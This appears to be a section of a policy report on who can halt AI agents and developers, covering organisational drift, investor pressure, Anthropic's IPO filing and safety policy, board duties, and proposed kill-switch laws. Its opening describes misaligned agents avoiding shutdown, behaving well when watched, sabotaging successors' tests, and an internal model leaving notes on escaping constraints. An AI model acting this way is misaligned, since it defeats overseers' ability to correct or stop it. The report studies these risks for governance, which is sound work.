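The analysis so far treats a fault as an accident and assumes that the agent doesn't affect how likely an alarm is, how soon somebody acts on it or how much a halt costs. A misaligned agent might affect all three. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why without assuming any hostility. A system may achieve more of its objective if it keeps running, so continued operation can become useful as a means even if it isn't a goal. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI need not resist intervention.

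If an agent tried to avoid being stopped, it might operate where the stop command doesn't reach, behave well whenever it might be monitored, or overstate how much the company needs it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how checks gradually weaken, but they don't cover this possibility because their method assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

Pistillo and colleagues are most concerned about a misaligned agent that helps to build its successor. In what they call a "misalignment cycle", an AI developer delegates part of its research to such an agent without knowing it is misaligned. The agent influences the next model's training so that the new model has a similar flaw, and it sabotages the tests that would have revealed the flaw. The developer then deploys the new model, which is more capable, and the process repeats. They call their diagram of the cycle illustrative,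 and the evidence for the cycle's steps is very uneven.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents do much of the work of building the next model | Observed at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Some internal agents act against their developer's intentions | Observed in several incidents in 2026 |
| Standard tests fail to identify a misaligned model | Observed with models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned |
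| A misaligned agent passes its flaw to its successor or sabotages the successor's tests | Conjectured |
| The flaw persists and becomes more dangerous over several generations | Conjectured |

The closest thing to evidence for the fourth step is a Reuters report, relayed by Transformer, that an internal OpenAI model left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. The notes were apparently meant for future versions of the model, but leaving notes falls far short of changing how a successor is trained.

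The cycle also requires the flaw to get past the developer's checks every time. If it has a 50% chance of doing so in each generation, it survives three generations in 12.5% of cases. If it has a 95% chance, it survives all three in 86% of cases. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why it matters so much whether the checks are independent of the agents that build the model. Shared blind spots would raise the chance towards 95%, and checks by people or differently built models could lower it.

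If a cycle did begin, the developer would have to return to a version from before the flaw, because halting the current model wouldn't be enough. It would need to know when the flaw appeared, and it would lose much of what it had built since, so stopping would set it back further with every generation. Lotz reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later ones. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but it would also give the company two weeks to look for a flaw before any successor depends on the new model.

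## How deadlines and investors push teams to keep deploying

A two-week wait before using a new model protects an AI developer only if its managers keep to it when they are behind schedule. Research on accidents and failed projects describes three ways people come to continue something they would once have stopped.

### Drift, normalisation and escalation

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how organizations drift slowly toward accidents. People can do most jobs in many ways, as long as the company can afford the work, staff can sustain the effort, and the work is careful enough to avoid an accident. Managers press for lower costs and staff find easier ways to work, and both tend to bring an accident closer. Everyone notices cost and effort daily, but few people notice how close an accident is, because a well-protected system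 keeps working after one of its safeguards has weakened.

Suppose engineers at the payments firm watch the first hour of payments after every release. As the number of releases grows from ten a week to sixty, they gradually shorten their checks, to ten minutes after a year. Nobody has changed a rule, but the engineers no longer see faults that take half an hour to appear.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. Engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, decided there was enough safety margin, and kept flying. As the damage recurred, they came to expect it, and after each safe return they accepted a wider range of damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.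 The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle launched, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger disaster. By the 3/n rule applied earlier to unflagged transcripts, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in eight.

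Escalation of commitment begins when people get bad news about a choice they made. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a manager dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Half first chose which division would receive $10 million, and the other half learned that a previous manager had chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had since done well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division $13.1 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8.4 million and $9.4 million on average, slightly less than half.

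Staw thought the students were justifying their first decision. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people are more likely to persist with a decision if they were responsible for it, although responsibility is one influence among many. Another, by Stefan Roth and colleagues in 2015, found that money already spent also has an effect, which varies with the type of decision. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in 2009. Students who chose a division presumably thought it was better and may still have thought so, whereas many who inherited the choice would have picked the other. Once the researchers accounted for these preferences, the effect of responsibility largely disappeared.

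The three processes would leave different traces at the payments firm:

| | What the firm's records would contain | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (Rasmussen) | Checks that get shorter as the workload grows, with no decision to shorten them | Fewer releases or more staff |
| Normalisation (Vaughan) | Written exceptions, each citing the last one as evidence of safety | A reviewer who goes back to the original limit |
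| Escalation (Staw) | Poor results, then more money from the manager who chose the agent | Giving the decision to somebody else |

A team can show all three at once. It may also continue because continuing is the better choice, so more spending after bad results is not enough to establish escalation.

### What reaches the team

Investors seldom speak to the engineers who run an agent. The engineers usually feel investor pressure through a launch date, a usage target or a budget for fewer staff.

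In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests may have been adequate, but a fixed end date leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

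Usage targets have spread to companies that don't develop AI. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture had told senior staff they would need to use its AI tools regularly to be promoted to leadership roles. The same month it reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. That report also said that an Amazon cloud service was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon blamed a person's misconfigured access permissions and said that any tool could have caused the same problem.

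Amazon may be right, and no public evidence connects the target to that decision. But because the target counts how often people use the tool, a developer who tries the agent on a task, finds it unsuitable and goes back to working by hand looks worse than one who leaves it running.

Some companies count on savings from an AI system before they know whether it works. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs, and let the staff stay. The bank reversed its decision within weeks, which is evidence that escalation is not inevitable, but it could do so easily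 because most of the staff were still there.

Suppose the payments firm tells its investors in month 15 that operations will cost $2 million less next year, and cuts 12 posts from its budget. In month 18 the agent turns out to make twice as many refund errors as expected. Before the announcement, in month 14, the head of operations could have asked for a longer trial. Now she has to ask the chief executive to break a promise to investors, and the people who could have taken over the refunds have left.

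### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed for a share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended the filing on 2 November. Companies selling shares to the American public must list the risks, and their lawyers tend to list them broadly because investors can sue over a serious risk the company omitted. Listing a risk therefore doesn't mean that something has gone wrong, or indicate how likely it is. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic's is still long, at 93 of 335 pages.

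New models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, according to Anthropic's IPO filing. In a draft from September, the company called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development", Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Anthropic described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures.

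Anthropic has disclosed several risks of relying on its own AI. Models could pass flaws to the successors they help build, and these flaws might be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to a disclosure quoted by CBS News. Progress could also go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Yet Anthropic also presents this reliance as commercially necessary. As thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

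According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the November amendment adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting it would trigger additional safety rules. Pistillo and colleagues note that, according to the same document, Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but the document does not specify which decisions.

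Anthropic's spending commitments help explain why slowing down is expensive. The company has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of September and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. After the first year, payments average roughly $116 billion a year through 2030. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so Anthropic has to grow considerably just to pay for computing it has already ordered.

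Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it isn't short of money yet. But many of its costs are fixed while its revenue depends on usage, and it owes some of the largest cloud payments "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. If Anthropic paused training, customers could keep paying for its existing models, but if it had to withdraw those models for a week, it would lose about $1.3 billion in sales at the third-quarter rate and still owe its computing bills.

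Anthropic's shareholders will have little direct power to object to a pause. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the filing warns shareholders they may find it difficult to replace directors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts brutal quarterly calls with investors if rivals do better. The founders could withstand that pressure, but their votes couldn't release the company from a contract with a cloud provider.

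OpenAI has made promises on a similar scale. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and in February 2026 CNBC reported that the company had given investors a spending target of about $600 billion by 2030. Because the later figure is a target, it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's signed contracts. Investors who buy into either company at the valuations under discussion are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* reports that in September OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation well above March's $852 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Leaves Valuation Undecided Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) reports that investors discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, though the company had set no price by 11 November.

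### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

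Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the risk to the world depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

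In the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay under certain conditions. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and it is clear that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

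None of these promises covers a close rival with weak safeguards, or one whose safeguards Anthropic can't assess. That is also when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals and "not hard commitments". Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, has the same main sections and still includes the appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

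Critics had complained about earlier changes too. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third, but released a third-level model without fully keeping that promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Some critics also recalled employees telling them that the policy was a firm commitment and that they should hold the company to it. Fortune (2026) contrasted the dropped pledge with Anthropic's call, a few months later, for the option to pause AI development.

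Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine he feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Gradually handing operational control to an AI system has the same problem.

Anthropic's argument is a serious one, because a pause by one company might not make the world any safer. But any developer, even a careless one, can make the same argument and cite the others as its reason to continue. A promise to stop also matters most when stopping is expensive.

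### Cause or coincidence?

Anthropic gives competition as the reason for this change. It is much less clear whether investors influenced it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* lists the events in order: the company dropped its last binding commitment, raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that the technology might be becoming too dangerous. The order is suggestive, but Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, denied to Time that the company had given in to market incentives.

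When a company has major events this often, timing is weak evidence of why it made a decision. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round 12 days before its new policy took effect, and Trump's order against the company came three days after. A critic could blame the policy on either. If a company has a large financial event every six weeks, a randomly chosen day has a two-in-three chance of falling within two weeks of one. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after its chief executive called for pacing the frontier. The release must have been in preparation long before, so the timing is little help in judging how he weighed pacing against releasing the model.

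Records from inside the organisation are better evidence, but even they can be hard to interpret. Investigators of the Challenger disaster heard testimony that a NASA manager had asked the booster company whether it wanted him to wait until April to launch. Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule. After years in the archives, she concluded that they had followed NASA's rules, and that schedule pressure had affected the decision mostly by shaping what people there came to regard as normal. For an AI developer, the most convincing evidence would be a dated recommendation to wait, a refusal that gives the launch date or the funding round as the reason, and similar cases in which managers had no deadline and did wait.

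### When companies hold back

Companies sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI was seeking new investment when Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Earlier that month, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

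These decisions cost less than a long halt would have. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited weeks for a successor. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so companies would have reason to hold it back even if they cared only about sales.

Investors have their own reasons to want caution. Knight Capital's shares fell by about three quarters in the two days after its trading software malfunctioned. CrowdStrike lost about a third of its market value within weeks of its faulty update in July 2024, and Delta Air Lines, a customer, sued the company. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation.

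This discipline has limits, though. CrowdStrike's shares had recovered by early 2025. Investors also can't lose more than they put in. Suppose releasing a model a month early earns a company $300 million but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage. If the whole company is worth $20 billion, its owners expect to lose at most $200 million from the accident, so they gain from the early release. The expected damage to everyone is $500 million, which is more than the release earns. If an accident at one company also harms its competitors, each company bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

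### Slowing down together

A hypothetical example with two AI developers shows why one firm's restraint may fail. Each firm can pause for three months or continue. An accident at either firm would cost each of them $100 billion. The chance of an accident is 4% if both continue, 3% if only one continues and 1% if both pause. A firm that pauses alone also loses $2.5 billion of business to the other. The table gives the first firm's expected loss.

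| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pauses | $1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Firm continues | $0.5 billion | $4 billion |

The firm loses less by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and lose $4 billion each, although each would lose only $1 billion if both paused.

The result depends on where the danger comes from. If the leading firm's model causes most of it, and pausing alone would cut the chance from 4% to 1%, the firm loses $3.5 billion by pausing and $4 billion by continuing, so it should pause whether or not the other does. This fits Anthropic's decision to keep a promise to delay when it has a clear lead. A larger prize for staying ahead strengthens the case for continuing. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's own expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

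In July 2026, employees of AI developers published an open statement called "Pacing the Frontier", whose first listed signatory is John Schulman. By mid-November it had 1,386 signatures. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

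Evaluators could make a joint slowdown more feasible, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. A company that agrees to pause needs to know whether its rivals have really paused, and it can't see into their data centres.

Other reactions were less supportive. Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", though his government agreed with China in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors but not the pace of development.

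In October thezvi concluded from Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company would not slow frontier development on its own. The following month, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model without waiting for other developers. This is the best evidence so far that a company can hold back alone under heavy commercial pressure, although Anthropic kept selling its existing models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since both called for a slowdown, on the same day. To remove the incentive in the table, they would also need Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers to join them.

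## Who can order a halt under company rules and law

Before AI developers can slow down together, someone inside each company needs the right to order a slowdown. A payments firm that wants to stop a single agent also needs someone with the right to order the halt.

### Raising and lowering an agent's authority

The payments firm's rules let the head of operations raise the agent's refund limit but don't mention lowering it. An engineer who notices a run of doubtful refunds at 2 a.m. can shut down the copy of the agent that is paying them. Cutting the limit to $50 would leave the clerks with hundreds of claims in the morning, and she may not know whether she also has the right to do that, so she phones somebody or waits.

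Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in the public documents on which they based their generic AI developer. One named role can expand deployment by allowing a temporary deployment before an audit, but they found no matching role with the power to reduce it. The documents also describe an authority to pause, restrict or reroute work without naming who holds it.

They don't conclude that nobody has these powers, since a company may have assigned them without saying so in public. Somebody who can approve a deployment can presumably also refuse it, but a company can't assume that the same person can withdraw a system already in use. Withdrawal interrupts everyone who depends on the system, while refusing a new deployment disappoints the people who wanted it.

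Company policies name bodies that review serious risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists that year's arrangements. Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, several Google councils would approve Google DeepMind's response plans, and an advisory group at OpenAI would report to the company's leadership and a board committee. These bodies may be well suited to deciding whether to release a model next month, but they are less useful to an engineer who has seven minutes to stop a bad release.

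### What a board has to do

A board can order managers to stop almost anything, but the law seldom requires it to. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and in Delaware the relevant duty comes from a 1996 case about the health-care company Caremark. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious compliance problems to them, and must not consciously ignore its warnings.

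In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no process requiring managers to report problems to it. Blue Bell's managers had followed some food-safety regulations, but this didn't show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor a risk the court called "mission critical".

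Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to prove that directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest theory in corporate law to win on. Even *Marchand* decided only that the suit could go ahead. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds after a huge cyberattack, although the shareholders alleged that the board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. One problem was that the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law. Shareholders who sue over an AI agent could face the same problem as long as few laws require companies to be able to stop one.

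If the payments firm's directors receive a quarterly report on the agent and discuss it for ten minutes, they probably satisfy the duty, even if the agent wrote the report. A court would ask whether the directors had tried in good faith to stay informed, but probably not whether anyone could have halted a faulty release within 25 minutes. The duty still gives a board that has never discussed the agent a reason to start.

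### Public benefit companies, a trust and a committee

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty protects a board that orders an expensive halt but doesn't require the board to order one. Under Delaware law, directors meet the duty with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. Even if the payments firm were a public benefit corporation, the shoppers whose money its agent moves could not sue over that balance.

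Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that they could elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Their appointments have included Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. The trustees can't order a halt themselves, so they would have to persuade the directors they chose or replace them. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. There is no public record of the Trust forcing Anthropic to stop anything.

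OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power, because it can require safety measures up to halting a release. Delaware's attorney general announced conditions protecting that power when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and they keep the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that he couldn't say whether it had ever used this power, because its proceedings are confidential. The power to halt releases also may not cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models in its July and September incidents were running inside the company.

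In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board clearly had the formal authority to dismiss him, but it had little real power once the staff and investors took his side. The dismissal did not concern halting a model, but a board that ordered a long halt might face opposition from the same groups.

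The halts of 2026 suggest that managers are more likely than boards to order one. Anthropic's chief executive announced its November delay, and OpenAI described its pauses as company decisions.

### Laws for developers

Directors would have less discretion if a law required a halt. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. State laws fill part of the gap, and the most relevant ones apply to developers of the largest models.

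California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of those internal risks, by default every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

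None of this requires the developer to be able to shut a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required that, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise to stop enforceable. If a company's framework says it will pause under certain conditions and it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the penalty is a weak reason to keep such a promise. A company that wants to avoid even this small legal risk can promise less. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its broader pledge to pause, though the timing alone doesn't show that the law played any part.

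New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 seems to be similar. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill lists it with the New York and California laws as closely related state laws on frontier safety, in a passage about rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

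*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes the broader criticism that developers' duties mostly begin when they release a model to others. Before then, they have to disclose very little about how they use it themselves, though SB 53 is a partial exception. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, argues that some existing rules could in theory cover internal use, but notes that other experts see it as a possible loophole. This matters a great deal for a handover because an AI developer could let agents run most of its research without releasing anything.

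### Laws for firms that use AI

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a stop button. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to design them so that a person can oversee, override and safely halt them. Article 26 requires firms that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If a firm has reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

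Neither article is binding yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Law | Who has the duties | Does it require the ability to stop the system? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers | No: publish a framework, comply with it and report | In force |
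| New York RAISE Act | Developers | No: much the same | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers | Apparently not | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, by design | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Firms using high-risk systems | Yes: staff with authority to oversee it, and suspension if it poses a risk | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

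Even after those dates, most of what the payments firm's agent does would probably fall outside the rules. Paying refunds and releasing software aren't on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the firm also let the agent decide which shoppers may pay in instalments, that work could count as credit scoring, and the rules would apply to it. The firm would then need someone with authority to stop the agent from lending, but the Act wouldn't require anyone to have that authority over software releases, where a fault could double-charge 200 customers a minute.

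### Emergency powers before Congress

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would let the government order a halt. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to block new requests, restrict users, cut a system's computing power, switch off single capabilities or shut the whole system down, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, in proportion to the danger. Incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage through unintended behaviour. The company would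 carry out the order itself, because the government would have no switch of its own.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would give a similar power to the secretary of commerce. Her summary describes provisional orders that last up to 45 days and final orders that last up to 90, which the secretary could renew only after a new finding. The secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

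| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Requires companies to be able to shut systems down | Yes | Not explicitly |
| Lets the government order a halt | After a listed incident | When catastrophe is imminent |
| Covers a developer's internal use | Doubtful | Yes |
| Largest daily civil penalty for defying an order | $20 million | $10 million per violation |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises doubt about whether the Kill Switch Act covers internal use. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill may not apply to the incident that prompted it.

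The penalties are also small compared with revenue. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter. If it were ordered to withdraw all its models, a $20 million penalty would be about a ninth of what it could earn in a day by disobeying. The penalty alone wouldn't ensure compliance, but few companies would openly defy such an order, and the FRONTIER Act would make wilful violations a crime.

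Neither bill would stop a gradual handover by itself. A company could reach the point where nobody there can check its agents' work, even though no incident on the first bill's list has occurred and officials cannot demonstrate an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to act earlier by pushing companies to close gaps in their safeguards. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly points out that the same bill would require developers to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody, but would let the government intervene only over large dangers.

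### Should a government have this power?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues against the Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it very unlikely that officials could use the power fast enough to help with a cyber intrusion, and more likely that they would use it wrongly. He also expects companies to do only what the rules require, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

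Thierer is probably right about speed. OpenAI took up to 2 hours and 48 minutes to end its September incident, and the Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days just to report one. A federal order would matter more when the danger continues for weeks and the company doesn't want to stop. In the earlier example of a $4 million halt, the halt becomes worth its cost to society as a whole when the chance of a serious fault reaches 5%, but to the firm only when it reaches 20%. A government could order a halt when the chance is between those two levels.

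The risk that officials would misuse a shutdown power is harder to dismiss. Trump's February order against Anthropic concerned the government's own purchases, but it shows that an administration may use its power over an AI company in a policy dispute. A shutdown power could do far more damage if used this way. The FRONTIER Act's hearing, time limits and court review would reduce this risk. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe.

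An order could also force a sudden change on thousands of firms that have done nothing wrong. If the government shut down the model behind the payments firm's agent, the firm would have to replace or remove it that day. Anadolu Agency reports that the Kill Switch Act could require the developer to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. This would help unless the earlier version had the same flaw.

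### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the new Congress begins in January. The FRONTIER Act was in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

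Much of the dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state law. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in the areas that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but didn't want it to displace state laws before federal replacements are ready. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to displace only weaker state laws. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. No law now in force comes as close to addressing handover. Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes.

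The Senate has also been slow to act. In September, Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a request that a single objection could block. It failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

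Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier safety from both parties, but President Trump, a Republican, can veto bills Congress passes and has resisted measures that might hold the industry back.

### The accord and evaluators inside companies

Most federal oversight of the largest developers is voluntary for now, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The White House accord of September relies mainly on internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These auditors can report a problem but have no legal power to make a company stop.

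Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who would be closer to the work. An embedded evaluator might notice that engineers have started approving releases after ten seconds, which no published report would reveal. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies would still control the evaluators' access. The companies might also control what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

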